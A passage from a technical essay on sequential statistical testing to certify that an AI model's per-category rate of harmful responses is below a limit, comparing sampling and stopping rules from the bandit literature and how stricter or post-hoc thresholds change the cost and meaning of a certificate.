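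The tester can reach the ideal split without knowing it. The tester runs a separate Wald test in each category, stops testing a category once its account reaches 20, and issues the certificate when all twelve accounts have reached 20. Each account can use the full δ, because a false certificate can be issued only if a category over the limit passes its test. If the tester happened to bet on the true rate in each category, the average total would be close to 20,200 samples. The strict minimum is about 17,900, so sharing information between categories could not save much more on a model that passes. Almost all of the saving over equal sampling comes from stopping early in the easy categories.

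### When one category fails

Now replace the 0.8% category with one that fails 3% of the time. The correct verdict is a refusal, and to overturn it an alternative model would have to bring every failing category below the limit. The least change that does so moves each failing category to just below θ and leaves the passing ones as they are, which gives

$$\frac{1}{T^*}=\max_w\sum_{i:\,p_i>\theta}w_i\,d(p_i,\theta).$$

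This is a weighted average of distances, in which the passing categories count as zero. It is largest when all the weight is on the largest distance, which belongs to the category with the highest failure rate. Hence

$$T^*=\frac{1}{d(p_{\max},\theta)},$$

and the ideal tester would test only the worst category. In the example, d(0.03, 0.01) is about 0.0132 and its inverse is 76, so about 230 tests could in principle be enough to refuse the certificate. Certifying the passing model takes almost 90 times as many.

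The two formulas differ because a certificate must hold for all twelve categories, while a refusal needs only one category to be over the limit. The difference would be smaller, but would remain, if the failing category were as hard to tell from the limit as the passing ones. In a model with twelve categories at the same distance from the limit, certifying takes twelve times as many samples as refusing.

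Additional failing categories do not lower this minimum. If two categories each fail 3% of the time, the tester needs the same total number of tests whether it tests either one or divides the tests between them. Under this bound, naming a failing category requires no more samples than refusing to certify, because the ideal tester can take all its evidence from one category.

### A verdict for every category

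Full classification doesn't have this shortcut, because the correct answer is the whole list of verdicts, which changes if any one category crosses θ in either direction. The hardest alternatives to exclude are again those that move one category across θ, whether or not the model passes overall. The derivation for the passing model therefore applies to every model, and T\* is always the sum of 1/d(p_i, θ).

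The next table compares the two goals for both versions of the model, again with ln(1/δ) as the multiplier.

| Goal and split | Last category at 0.8% | Last category at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or refuse, ideal split | 20,200 | 230 |
| Certify or refuse, equal sampling | 166,000 | 2,700 |
| Classify every category, ideal split | 20,200 | 6,600 |
| Classify every category, equal sampling | 166,000 | 23,200 |

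For a model that passes in every category, a full classification takes as many tests as the certificate. For the failing model, it takes almost thirty times as many tests as a refusal. If the 0.5% category failed 1.1% of the time instead, the tester could still refuse the certificate after about 230 tests in the 3% category, but a full classification would take about 66,000, nearly all of them needed to show that 1.1% is above the 1% threshold.

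The fixed-budget limit of Locatelli and colleagues also depends on a sum over categories. It holds even for a tester who knows how far each category's failure rate is from the threshold, but not whether it is above or below.

A tester might also ask which category has the highest failure rate. The minimum number of samples for that question is not a simple sum, because the answer depends on comparisons between categories, whereas with a fixed threshold each category's distance can be calculated separately. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier show for two arms (here, categories) that changing one arm at a time underestimates the minimum. The alternative that is hardest to rule out moves both arms towards a common value and swaps their order. For more arms, Garivier and Kaufmann have to compute the ideal shares of samples numerically. With success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, the second-best arm should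 get about 42% of the samples, more than the best arm, which should get about 39%.

### What the bound leaves out

The figure of 20,200 tests for the passing model applies only if the tester bets on the right rate in every category. A real tester has to learn the rates during the run, which takes extra tests. The simple rule from the discussion of confidence sequences certifies a category once n·d(p̂, θ) reaches ln(1/δ) + ln(n + 1). If the observed rates match the true ones, this rule needs about 1,530 tests in each 0.1% category, 7,700 in the 0.5% category and 64,900 in the 0.8% category. The total is about 88,000, more than four times the ideal. Equal sampling under the same rule would take about 780,000, so stopping early in easy categories still saves many tests. Better stopping rules need fewer extra tests, and the extra tests make up a smaller share of the total as δ gets smaller, but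 at δ = 5% they can outnumber the tests that the bound requires.

For the failing model, the figure of 230 tests assumes that the tester goes straight to the bad category, so it leaves out the search. A category that fails 3% of the time produces its first failure after 33 tests on average, and until then its results look no worse than a safe category's. A tester who spreads the tests evenly across categories will have run about 400 in total by that point. Refusing the certificate is therefore likely to take somewhere between 230 tests and the 2,700 that equal sampling needs, even with a stopping rule that wastes no tests.

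Kaufmann and colleagues prove that some of this search is unavoidable for *symmetric* tests, which behave the same way however the categories are labelled. The restriction is necessary because a tester who always begins with one category, such as weapons, could find the problem there by luck.

Their argument starts from a borderline model in which every category fails at exactly θ. Raising all the rates very slightly makes it a clear failure and lowering them slightly makes it a pass, and the test results would hardly change. A valid test can't give both verdicts with high probability on nearly identical results, so on the borderline model it stops with probability at most 2δ. Instead it keeps sampling, and by symmetry it spreads its tests evenly. The first few results from any real model look much like results from the borderline one, so the test has to spread those early tests too. For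 each category i, the proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N_i]\ \ge\ \frac{2\,(1-2K\delta)^3}{27\,K^2\,k},\qquad k=\max_j d(p_j,\theta).$$

(The published statement is weaker, with 1 − 2δK³ in place of the cube.) Kaufmann and colleagues then add these compulsory tests to the earlier bound. On a failing model, a compulsory test in a passing category adds one full test to the total, because it provides no evidence for refusing to certify the model. A compulsory test in a category that fails less badly than the worst adds only part of a test, because it provides some of that evidence.

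The result shows that every category needs some testing, but it is far too weak to use for planning. With 12 categories and δ = 5%, the expression is negative, so it gives no information. Even with δ close to zero, the minimum it guarantees is only about 0.04 tests per category in the example with the 3% failure rate, and the eleven passing categories together add less than half a test. Kaufmann and colleagues leave open how the true minimum depends on K.

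Their simulations show that the samples omitted from T\* ln(1/δ) matter at ordinary error levels. With ten arms, some on each side of the threshold, their best sampling method used roughly T\* ln(1/δ) plus a constant number of samples on average. Even at the smallest δ they tried, it still sampled arms other than the worst one, which is the only arm the ideal tester would sample. Another simulation used 100 arms and δ = 10%, with a varying number of arms failing by the same margin and the rest exactly at the threshold. Pooling evidence from several failing arms does not change T\*, which is the same however many arms fail, but a stopping rule that pooled used fewer samples than one that judged each arm separately.

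The minimum number of samples for refusing a certificate is independent of the number of categories, K, only as the error probability δ goes to zero. The same restriction applies to a related problem in drug trials. Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017), in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, look for the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target. If toxicity always rises with the dose, the ideal tester samples only the best dose and its immediate neighbours, so the bound does not depend on the number of doses. Garivier et al. warn that this holds only as δ goes to zero, and they do not expect it to be true at moderate error levels.

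A method that reaches the bound as δ goes to zero can also perform badly at δ = 5%. Tuynman and Degenne simulated two arms, one on the failing side of the threshold and the other exactly at it. They adapted Garivier and Kaufmann's method, which reaches the bound in this limit, to update its sampling shares at only a few fixed times. The adapted method had a high average sample size, while their own method, which has a guarantee at every δ, avoided the problem. They attribute the difference to the older method's guarantee on sample size being only asymptotic, and note that earlier work had found the same weakness in the original version, which updates after every sample.

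## Choosing which category to test next

Because the stopping rule controls the error probability, the tester can pick the next category for any reason, such as an earlier model's failures or a colleague's suspicion, as long as they pick it before seeing the test's result. How much the choice changes the number of tests depends mainly on whether the model passes.

### When every category passes

*Equal sampling* is easy to run and needs no estimates, but it keeps testing categories that already have enough evidence for a decision. In the example with twelve categories and a 1% limit (ten with failure rates of 0.1%, one at 0.5% and one at 0.8%), it takes about eight times the ideal 20,200 tests.

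A tester who runs *separate sequential tests* avoids this waste by stopping in each category as soon as that category's betting account reaches 1/δ. The number of tests a category needs then depends only on its own results, so testing privacy before weapons, or alternating between them, gives the same total. If the stopping rule also uses failure rates estimated from the results so far, that total approaches the lower bound as δ shrinks. A better order can therefore save almost no tests on a model that passes.

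Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues (2019) compared sampling rules in a simulation in *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem*. They took the rates at which 20 groups of web users clicked on advertisements, multiplied them by 100 to get rates between 1.0% and 6.2%, and set a limit of about 6.6%. Three different rules each took 150,780 tests on average at δ = 1% and 174,780 at δ = 0.1%.

Separate tests rely on *elimination*, meaning that a resolved category stays resolved. Many adaptive methods instead require enough evidence in every category at the same time. Suppose a category's account reaches 20 after 332 clean tests and then a further test fails. The account drops to 2, and without elimination the tester has to build it up again. With elimination, the tester would have stopped testing that category at 20. Stopping there is safe because Ville's inequality limits the chance that a bad category's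 account *ever* reaches 20. Tirinzoni and Degenne (2022) prove in *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* that adding elimination to any sampling rule never delays the verdict if the required amount of evidence stays the same. In their experiments, elimination mainly reduced computing time, with a smaller reduction in samples.

### When a category fails

Suppose the twelfth category fails 3% of the time instead of 0.8%. In the ideal case, about 230 tests in that category are enough to refuse the certificate. A tester who finishes one category before starting the next needs only those 230 tests if the bad category is tested first, but about 6,600 if it is tested last, because certifying the other eleven takes about 6,400. The average over all positions is about 3,400. A tester who rotates through the categories needs about 2,700, wherever the bad one is.

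Rotation is therefore a reasonable default for a tester who has no idea which category's failure rate is above the threshold. The adaptive rules below are meant to do better by moving tests towards that category as soon as the results suggest which one it is.

### Testing the category with the highest upper bound

After each test, the tester computes an upper confidence bound on every category's failure rate and next tests the category with the highest bound. The certificate requires every bound to be below θ, so this rule picks the category whose bound is furthest above θ. Kaufmann and colleagues call the rule LCB, for lower confidence bound, because in their setting the means should be high.

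On a passing model, the categories' bounds fall together and reach θ at about the same time. Each category has then had just enough tests to rule out a failure rate of θ, which is the ideal way to divide the tests. For normally distributed results, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the total number of tests matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero.

On a failing model, the rule spends too many tests on safe categories. The tester can refuse the certificate only when the *lower* bound of the worst category rises above θ. At that point its upper bound is still well above its true rate p_max, by about as much as the lower bound is below it. The rule returns to the worst category only while that category has the highest upper bound, so the tester must first bring the upper bounds of all the safe categories below this level. With normally distributed results of variance 1 and a single failing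 category, Kaufmann and colleagues show that each safe category i receives at least about

$$\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{(2p_{\max}-\theta-p_i)^2}$$

tests. The number of tests in the worst category is also proportional to ln(1/δ), so the wasted share does not shrink as δ gets stricter. Under an optimal rule it would fall to zero.

The same reasoning applies to the example with a 3% category, using bounds based on the information distance with no allowance for repeated looks. When the 3% category's lower bound reaches 1%, its upper bound is about 6.6%. Getting the other categories' upper bounds below 6.6% takes about 47 tests in each 0.1% category and 60 in the 0.5% category. The total is about 760 tests, more than three times the ideal 230 but far fewer than the 2,700 for rotation.

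The highest-upper-bound rule has another drawback if the tester may run out of tests. All the bounds reach θ together, so the tester certifies almost nothing until the end. Suppose the model passes but the tester has to stop after 10,000 tests, about half of the ideal total. Under this rule, all twelve upper bounds would be at about 1.15%, and no category would have passed. A tester who rotated through the unresolved categories would have certified eleven, with an upper bound of about 1.2% on the last. So order can matter on a passing model too, because it determines what the tester can report after an unfinished run.

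### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, picks the next category partly at random. The tester starts with a prior distribution for each category's failure rate, for example one that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each test result updates that category's distribution into a posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is given the results so far. The tester then draws one rate at random from each category's posterior and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with few tests has a wide posterior and sometimes produces a high draw, so the tester still samples it from time to time.

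As results accumulate, the worst category almost always gets the highest draw, so its share of the tests approaches 100%, which is the ideal allocation for a failing model. If a single category is worst, Thompson sampling with a suitable stopping rule therefore matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero.

On a passing model, Thompson sampling also concentrates on the category with the highest failure rate, even though that rate is below θ. This is the wrong allocation because the certificate requires evidence from every category.

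The number of extra tests this requires depends on δ. In the twelve-category example with δ = 5%, each category with a 0.1% failure rate needs about 445 tests. After 445 tests without a failure, its posterior still gives a 3% chance of a failure rate above 0.8%, so the rule still picks it fairly often. With δ at one in a million, each of these categories needs about 2,050 tests. By the end, the rule picks each one less than once in 50,000 tests, and the certificate would take millions of tests instead of the ideal 93,000.

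### Murphy sampling

Kaufmann and colleagues designed *Murphy sampling*, named after Murphy's law, to work in both cases. It adds one step to Thompson sampling. After drawing a failure rate for every category, if no rate is above θ, the tester redraws the whole set until at least one is. The tester then tests the category with the highest rate. In effect, the tester assumes that the model fails and tests each category with the probability that it is the worst one under that assumption.

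In an example with a limit of 1%, category A has had 445 tests without a failure and category B has had 200. If all failure rates were equally likely before testing, the chance that A's rate is above the limit is about 1%, and the chance for B is about 13%. Thompson sampling would test B next with a probability of 69%. Murphy sampling would test B with a probability of 93%, because it samples as if at least one category is over the limit, and that category is much more likely to be B.

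This keeps the evidence balanced across categories when the model passes. The posterior probability that category i is over the limit shrinks roughly like exp(−n_i d(p_i, θ)), where n_i is the number of tests it has had. A category with less evidence than the others is much more likely to be the one over the limit, so it gets nearly all the tests until it catches up. In the long run, n_i d(p_i, θ) is about the same for every category, which gives the ideal split of tests.

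If some category's failure rate is above θ, the evidence soon makes this nearly certain. Almost every set of draws then contains a rate above θ, so the tester discards very few sets. Murphy sampling then becomes ordinary Thompson sampling and concentrates on the worst category.

Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the shares of tests converge to the ideal ones in both cases, so the total number of tests matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. The sampling rule has no settings to tune, and only the stopping rule uses δ. The proof assumes that the information distances between possible failure rates are bounded, so it does not cover a category that never fails, which is a result testers may hope for.

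The extra step also takes computing time. In the example with A and B, about one set of draws in seven contains a rate above the limit. For a passing model with δ at one in a million, the tester would have to draw hundreds of thousands of sets per test near the end of the run. Kaufmann and colleagues found that at moderate δ their runs stopped before this became a problem. Like the highest-upper-bound rule, Murphy sampling certifies all of a passing model's categories at about the same time, so a run that ends early may certify few or none of them.

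### Track-and-Stop

After each test, *Track-and-Stop*, by Garivier and Kaufmann, puts the observed failure rates into the formula for the ideal shares and selects the category furthest behind its share. Misleading early results could leave a category with almost no tests, so any category that has had fewer than roughly √t of the t tests so far takes priority. Garivier and Kaufmann developed the method for finding the best arm and proved that it reaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. Only the formula for the shares changes for the all-pass question.

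Rare failures are a problem for this rule. Suppose a safe category has its first failure on its 50th test, while the others have had none. Its observed rate is now 2%, which is over the 1% limit, so the formula for a failing model applies. That formula gives the worst category all the tests except those that the √t rule reserves for the others. The tester will therefore concentrate on this category for about another 50 tests, until its observed rate is back to 1%. Murphy sampling reacts less abruptly because it uses the whole posterior instead of a single estimate.

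Naming a failing category is also difficult because several answers may be correct. If two categories both fail 3% of the time, small fluctuations can make the estimated worst category switch back and forth. A variant called Sticky Track-and-Stop commits to one answer that is still plausible. According to *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023), this variant is asymptotically optimal for naming any one arm on the chosen side of a threshold. The paper's own algorithm instead has an upper bound on the average number of samples that holds at every δ. It is designed to give an answer whenever the tester stops and, according to the paper, is not the best choice for fixed confidence.

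### Box and aggregate stopping rules

Kaufmann and colleagues combine these sampling rules with several stopping rules. Under the *box* rule, the tester checks each category separately, issues the certificate when every category's upper bound is below θ, and refuses it when any category's lower bound is above θ.

The *aggregate* rule certifies in the same way but can refuse certification based on pooled evidence. The tester adds up the tests and failures from a group of suspicious categories and computes their combined failure rate, which estimates a weighted average of the true rates. An average cannot be higher than its largest member, so if the evidence shows that the average is above θ, at least one category in the group must be above θ.

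The tester picks the group after seeing the results, so the rule has to allow for all the groups that might have looked bad by chance. For a group S with n_S tests and a combined rate p̂_S above θ, the requirement is roughly

$$n_S\,d(\hat p_S,\theta)\ \ge\ \ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln\left[K\binom{K}{|S|}\right]$$

plus an allowance for repeated looks. The logarithm of the bracket is the price of choosing a group. Under the box rule, ln K takes its place.

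With twelve categories and δ = 5%, the box rule requires about 5.5 units of evidence from a single category, and the aggregate rule requires about 10.9 from a group of three. If three categories each fail 3% of the time and the tester rotates among them, the box rule stops after about 416 tests in each category and the aggregate rule after about 275 in each. But a tester who concentrated on one of the three from the start would need only about 416 tests in total under the box rule. Pooling helps when the sampling rule can't identify the worst of several bad categories and has therefore spread the tests among them.

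A third rule in the comparison, the generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT), adds up the evidence n_i d(p̂_i, θ) from every category whose observed rate is above the limit. It does not pool the samples, and it compares the sum with a larger requirement.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the combinations of sampling and stopping rules on simulated arms whose results were normally distributed with variance 1, using a threshold of zero. One test case had ten arms with means evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so half were on the failing side. The ideal number of samples for this case is about 2 ln(1/δ), or 6 at δ = 5%. They ran each combination 5,000 times. Murphy sampling stopped sooner on average than the highest-upper-bound rule under all three stopping rules. For both sampling rules, the aggregate rule was at least as fast as the box rule, which was at least as fast as the GLRT. The highest-upper-bound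 rule also divided its tests among the arms almost exactly as the theory of its wasted share predicts.

Another test case had five arms on the passing side, with means from 0.5 to 1 and an ideal number of samples of about 21 ln(1/δ), or 64 at δ = 5%. Over 500 runs, Murphy sampling and the highest-upper-bound rule performed about equally well, and plain Thompson sampling took far longer. No run in either case gave a wrong verdict, so the stopping rules were stricter than δ required and used more samples than necessary.

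In the earlier 100-arm simulation, where pooling reduced the number of samples, the aggregate rule also outperformed the GLRT unless about 70 or more arms failed. When the failing arms had different margins, the GLRT was never better.

### Staying with one suspicious category

Tabata and colleagues study the same problem as all-pass certification, using machine faults and cancer diagnosis as examples. In cancer diagnosis, a slow device measures one point of a tissue image at a time, and a single cancerous area is enough for a diagnosis. They use two limits and accept either verdict for values between them.

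Their sampling rule, APT_P, calculates a score for each category from its n_i tests and observed failure rate p̂_i,

$$\sqrt{n_i}\,(\hat p_i-\theta),$$

and the tester picks the category with the highest score. Here θ is a point near the middle of the band. An untested category has a score of zero.

With θ at 1%, the tester starts by rotating through the categories, because a category with no failures has a negative score that falls with each test. Suppose one category then fails on its 30th test. Its observed rate is 3.3% and its score is positive, so the tester stays with it until either the evidence is strong enough to refuse the certificate, or about 70 more tests without a failure bring the observed rate down to 1% and the tester moves on.

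Tabata and colleagues compared APT_P with two rules for finding the highest failure rate. *UCB* tests the category with the highest upper bound, which is the observed rate plus an uncertainty margin. *LUCB* alternates between testing the category with the highest observed rate and the one with the highest upper bound. The simulation below used 100 categories, a band from 19% to 21%, and a δ of 1%. The figures are the average total number of tests over 100 runs, each with new random failure rates.

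| Categories above the middle of the band | APT_P | LUCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 338,200 | 341,000 | 344,300 |
| 1 | 8,500 | 6,300 | 9,400 |
| 25 | 130 | 170 | 330 |
| 50 | 120 | 180 | 420 |
| 100 | 60 | 170 | 600 |

With no failing category, the three rules differ by less than 2%. A single failing category cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 40, though the averages for that case are too uncertain to rank the rules. With many failing categories, UCB is the slowest because it divides its tests among several categories with similarly high rates, while APT_P keeps testing the first one that continues to look bad.

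In another simulation, the band ran from 10% to 30%. APT_P took fewer tests than UCB (about 11,700 versus about 15,400), even though no category had a failure rate above 20%, the middle of the band. Some categories had rates inside the band, where either verdict is acceptable. Tabata and colleagues think APT_P found such categories faster and stopped by calling one of them bad.

The theoretical guarantees show the same trade-off. If one category is clearly the worst, UCB finds it and is close to optimal as δ goes to zero. If m categories tie for worst, the guarantee for UCB allows m times as many tests, while APT_P is still close to optimal. But APT_P may keep testing a category that is only slightly over the limit when testing a much worse one would have shown sooner that some category is over. On the advertising data, APT_P was significantly faster when one category was over the limit,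 and LUCB was fastest when 4, 10 or 19 were over.

These guarantees do not establish how many tests the best possible rule would need at ordinary error levels. *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2025) and *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2026) study this question for a tester who must either name one arm on the chosen side of the threshold or answer "none".

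### Verdicts as they become ready

A developer may want to start repairing the first failing category while testing continues on the others. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) studies a procedure that outputs each verdict as soon as the evidence supports it. A "good arm" is one whose average reward is above a threshold. The good arms are the failing categories if harmful responses count as the reward, and the passing categories if harmless responses do, in which case the procedure issues certificates one at a time.

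Their algorithm, *HDoC*, tests each category once and then repeatedly picks the category with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{2n_i}},$$

where t is the total number of tests so far. When a category's lower confidence bound reaches the limit, the tester announces that it fails and stops testing it. When its upper bound falls below the limit, the tester removes it as passing. All the verdicts are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.

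Kano and colleagues compared HDoC with two other sampling rules. *LUCB-G* uses a wider uncertainty margin that depends on δ, so it explores more. *APT-G* picks the category with the least evidence that its failure rate is above or below the limit. In one experiment with ten categories, three had a failure rate of 10%, three had 90%, and the other four had 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%. The limit was 50% and δ was 5%. The table gives the average number of tests over 1,000 runs.

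| Verdict | HDoC | LUCB-G | APT-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failing category | 114 | 134 | 6,068 |
| Third | 187 | 197 | 6,473 |
| Fourth | 779 | 798 | 8,254 |
| Fifth | 5,629 | 5,703 | 10,161 |
| All ten classified | 10,264 | 10,258 | 10,243 |

The rules need almost the same number of tests to classify every category, because the order of testing does not change how many tests each one needs. But HDoC identifies the first failing category after about 1% of the total, while APT-G takes more than half because it starts with the hardest categories, those with failure rates of 45% and 55%, and leaves the obvious failures for later.

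This problem is worse when a category's failure rate is exactly at the threshold. Kano and colleagues simulated seven doses of an arthritis drug, one of which had an average effect exactly equal to the threshold. HDoC and LUCB-G found a first good dose after about 110 samples. APT-G spent nearly all its samples on the borderline dose and had not found any good dose after 100,000 samples.

HDoC's guarantee resembles the lower bound for refusing a certificate. As δ goes to zero, the number of tests needed to name the first λ failing categories depends mainly on the λ worst ones. The number of tests in the other categories grows only with ln ln(1/δ), but Kano and colleagues found that they were not negligible when δ was 5% or 0.5%.

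*lil'HDoC* (Tsai, Tsai and Lin, 2024) adapts the method for rates close to the limit. The tester starts with a larger batch of tests in every category and can then use a confidence bound that narrows faster as tests accumulate. The paper's simulation is unusually close to safety testing, with six categories at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.7% and a limit of 0.4%. Averaged over ten runs, lil'HDoC identified the first failing category after 267,000 tests and the second after 600,000, compared with 392,000 and 930,000 for HDoC. Classifying all six took 31.6 million with lil'HDoC and 55.1 million with HDoC.

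Both totals are far higher than necessary. For these six rates, the lower bound is about 64,000 tests at δ = 5%. The simple stopping rule based on n·d(p̂, θ) would need about 350,000, even with the error level divided equally among the six categories. HDoC and lil'HDoC use confidence bounds that, like Hoeffding's, don't account for the low variance of rare failures. At failure rates like these, replacing the confidence bound would reduce the number of tests far more than any change to the sampling rule.

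## How the threshold changes the cost and the meaning

Certifying that a category's failure rate is below 0.1% takes at least ten times as many tests as certifying that it is below 1%. It often takes far more, because the number of tests also depends on how close the true failure rate is to the limit.

### The cost of a stricter limit

To separate these two effects, write the true rate as a share c of the threshold, so that p = cθ. The information distance becomes

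$$d(c\theta,\theta)=c\theta\ln c+(1-c\theta)\ln\frac{1-c\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

When x is small, ln(1 − x) is close to −x. The second logarithm is therefore about θ − cθ, and the factor in front of it is about 1, which leaves

$$d(c\theta,\theta)\approx\theta\,(1-c+c\ln c).$$

The table gives the ideal number of tests, ln(1/δ)/d, at δ = 5%. As before, this assumes a tester who bets on the true rate. The first row is the zero-failure rule.

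| True rate as a share of the limit (c) | 1 − c + c ln c | θ = 1% | θ = 0.1% | θ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.670 | 445 | 4,470 | 44,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 1,940 | 19,500 | 195,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.0215 | 13,800 | 139,000 | 1,390,000 |

Along each row, the number of tests needed grows as 1/θ. The tester needs enough tests for a category with failure rate θ to produce a certain number of failures on average, and that number depends only on c. It is about 4.5 for c = 0.1 and about 139 for c = 0.8. Such a category fails less often when θ is lower, so reaching the same number of failures takes more tests.

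This growth rate applies only to methods that account for the low variance of rare failures. The sample-size formulas of Mohandas and of Tsai and colleagues depend on θ only through the squared gap (θ − p)². At a fixed c, the gap shrinks in proportion to θ, so the number of tests grows as 1/θ². For example, with a fixed-size Hoeffding bound, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of tests for a category that never fails from about 15,000 to about 1.5 million.

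Down each column, the true rate moves closer to the limit. If it is a small fraction s below the limit, so that c = 1 − s, the expression 1 − c + c ln c is about s²/2. The ideal number of tests is then roughly

$$\frac{2\,\theta\,\ln(1/\delta)}{(\theta-p)^2},$$

so halving the gap quadruples the cost. At a limit of 1%, a category at 0.8% needs 13,800 tests, one at 0.9% needs 57,300, and one at 0.99% needs 5.9 million.

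A developer who tightens the limit on an existing model faces both effects, because the model's failure rate stays the same. A category that fails 0.08% of the time needs about 415 tests against a limit of 1% and 139,000 against a limit of 0.1%. Making the limit ten times as strict therefore requires more than 300 times as many tests.

### Categories at the limit

If the true rate is exactly θ, the information distance is zero and evidence does not tend to build up. The bets in both betting accounts, one for passing the category and one for failing it, are then at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, each account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 90% chance that neither does and the test runs forever.

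The remedy is the band around the threshold described earlier, also called an *indifference zone*, which replaces the single limit with two. With limits of 0.8% and 1.2%, a category at exactly 1% can be resolved like any other, because testing steadily builds up evidence that its rate is above 0.8% and evidence that it is below 1.2%. In the ideal case, about 12,800 tests are enough to show that the rate is above 0.8%. The hardest rate to resolve, just under 1%, takes about 14,700 tests.

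The width of the zone therefore determines the maximum for the ideal number of tests, which has no limit without a zone. Halving the width, so that the zone runs from 0.9% to 1.1%, quadruples the maximum to about 59,000 tests.

The tester can avoid weakening the certificate by putting the whole zone below the limit, for example between 0.8% and 1%. A pass still means the rate is below 1%, but a category in the zone may be refused even though it meets the limit. For a safety certificate, this is usually a better mistake than passing a category that exceeds the limit. With this zone, the ceiling is about 53,000 tests.

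Wald's test has always had an indifference zone between the failure rate the tester assumes and the threshold. If a category's true rate falls in this zone, the test still ends, but neither of its error limits applies.

### Two measurements of strictness

Two studies from 2026 measured how often a certification procedure succeeds at different limits or different distances from the limit. Their statistical task is similar, although neither certifies a language model's failure rate by category and both use limits much looser than 1%.

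*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested models that score each input instead of writing a reply. A system built on such a model allows inputs that score below a cut-off and blocks the rest. The failure rate here is the share of allowed inputs that the system should have blocked. The study covered 47 model-dataset pairs, with δ = 10% and between 250 and 1,051 labelled examples for choosing the cut-off. Four of the six datasets concerned moderation or safety, and the other two concerned document search, where a failure means discarding a relevant document.

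| Limit on the failure rate | Pairs with a certificate (of 47) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 21.3% |
| 10% | 20 | 42.6% |
| 15% | 24 | 51.1% |
| 20% | 29 | 61.7% |
| 40% | 34 | 72.3% |
| 50% | 36 | 76.6% |

A certificate can be missing because no cut-off met the limit or because there were too few examples to show that one did, and the counts do not distinguish these cases. At the loosest limit, 50%, the main cause is poor model performance. Between 44% and 67% of the test examples were ones the system should catch, so a model that misses this limit can hardly tell them from the rest.

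Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured the effect of the gap more directly. They certify training data for simulated robots. Their procedure ranks recorded runs by a learned safety score and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It then uses a random sample of labelled runs to test whether at most 25% of the kept runs are unsafe, with δ = 10%. The *margin* is this limit minus the lowest unsafe share that any permitted cut-off achieves. The table shows how many labels the procedure needed for a 50% chance of a certificate.

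| Margin (percentage points) | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 20.9 | 64 |
| 12.7 | 140 |
| 6.1 | 501 |
| 3.7 | 1,064 |
| 1.4 | more than 3,200 |
| Zero or negative (six tasks) | never reached 50% |

The number of labels grew as the margin to the power −1.61, so halving the margin tripled the number of labels, whereas an inverse-square law would have quadrupled it. The finite pool of runs is a more likely cause of this slower growth than the one Haroon and Fleming give, which is that their procedure reaches further cut-offs as the sample grows. They prove that the procedure issues a certificate exactly when the first cut-off passes, so further cut-offs can't make a certificate more likely. In the main set of tasks, 200 labels covered between 5% and 22% of the pool, so 1,064 labels would cover roughly a quarter or more, and a sample of that size leaves less uncertainty about the rest. A tester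 who can always draw new prompts doesn't have this advantage and should expect the inverse square.

The study also shows that certificates can be unreliable when few candidates can meet the limit. On one task, even the safest runs that the procedure could select were over the limit. In 6,000 simulated samples of 200 labels, the procedure issued 283 certificates, all of them wrong. The guarantee still held, because these were less than 5% of the samples and the guarantee allowed 10%, but nobody should have trusted a certificate for that task. The same can happen when a tester sets a limit so strict that almost no model meets it.

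### Choosing the limit after seeing the results

A tester may prefer to run the tests first and then report the strictest threshold that the results support. This is valid only with some methods.

A confidence sequence lets the tester choose the threshold after seeing the results. At any moment, the tester can claim that the failure rate is below any threshold above the current upper bound. Suppose a category has failed twice in 2,000 tests. The simple rule based on n·d(p̂, θ) gives an upper bound of about 0.84%, so the tester can claim a rate below 1% or 0.9%, but not below 0.5%.

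The Clopper–Pearson bound is also valid for any limit chosen afterwards, but only if the sample size was fixed beforehand. For the same two failures, the bound is about 0.31%.

If Wald's test certifies that a category's failure rate is below 1%, the rate is also below 2%, but the certificate doesn't show whether it is below 0.5%. The same bets may also be useless for testing a stricter limit. A tester who bet on a rate of 0.1% has no evidence that the rate is below a limit of 0.1%, because no bet wins or loses anything when the rate bet on equals the limit. Recalculating the account with a bet on 0.01% would mean placing bets after seeing the outcomes, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

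With several categories, the tester can still choose one common limit after testing and keep 95% confidence in it. Suppose each category has its own 95% upper bound, and the tester claims that every failure rate is below the highest of these bounds. The claim can be false only if the bound for the category with the highest true failure rate is too low, which has a probability of at most 5%. Reporting a separate limit for each category is more likely to produce an error, because then every bound has to be correct.

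Messoudi and Mansar's simplest data-based rule picks the most permissive cut-off whose observed failure rate is within the limit, and makes no allowance for choosing it after seeing the data. On new data, the failure rate was over the limit in 108 of 209 cases. They compared this rule with *Learn Then Test*, which fixes the order of the cut-offs in advance, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. It can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first cut-off in the list whose true failure rate is over the limit, which happens with probability at most δ. With this method, the failure rate on new data was over the limit in 12 of 153 cases, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

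A limit chosen after testing may be statistically sound and still be a poor standard. Enough tests will show that any model's failure rate is below *some* limit, so a developer who picks the limit last can always announce a certificate. "Below 0.84%" is a measurement, and it counts as a pass only if someone decided before testing that 0.84% was acceptable.

### Different limits for different harms

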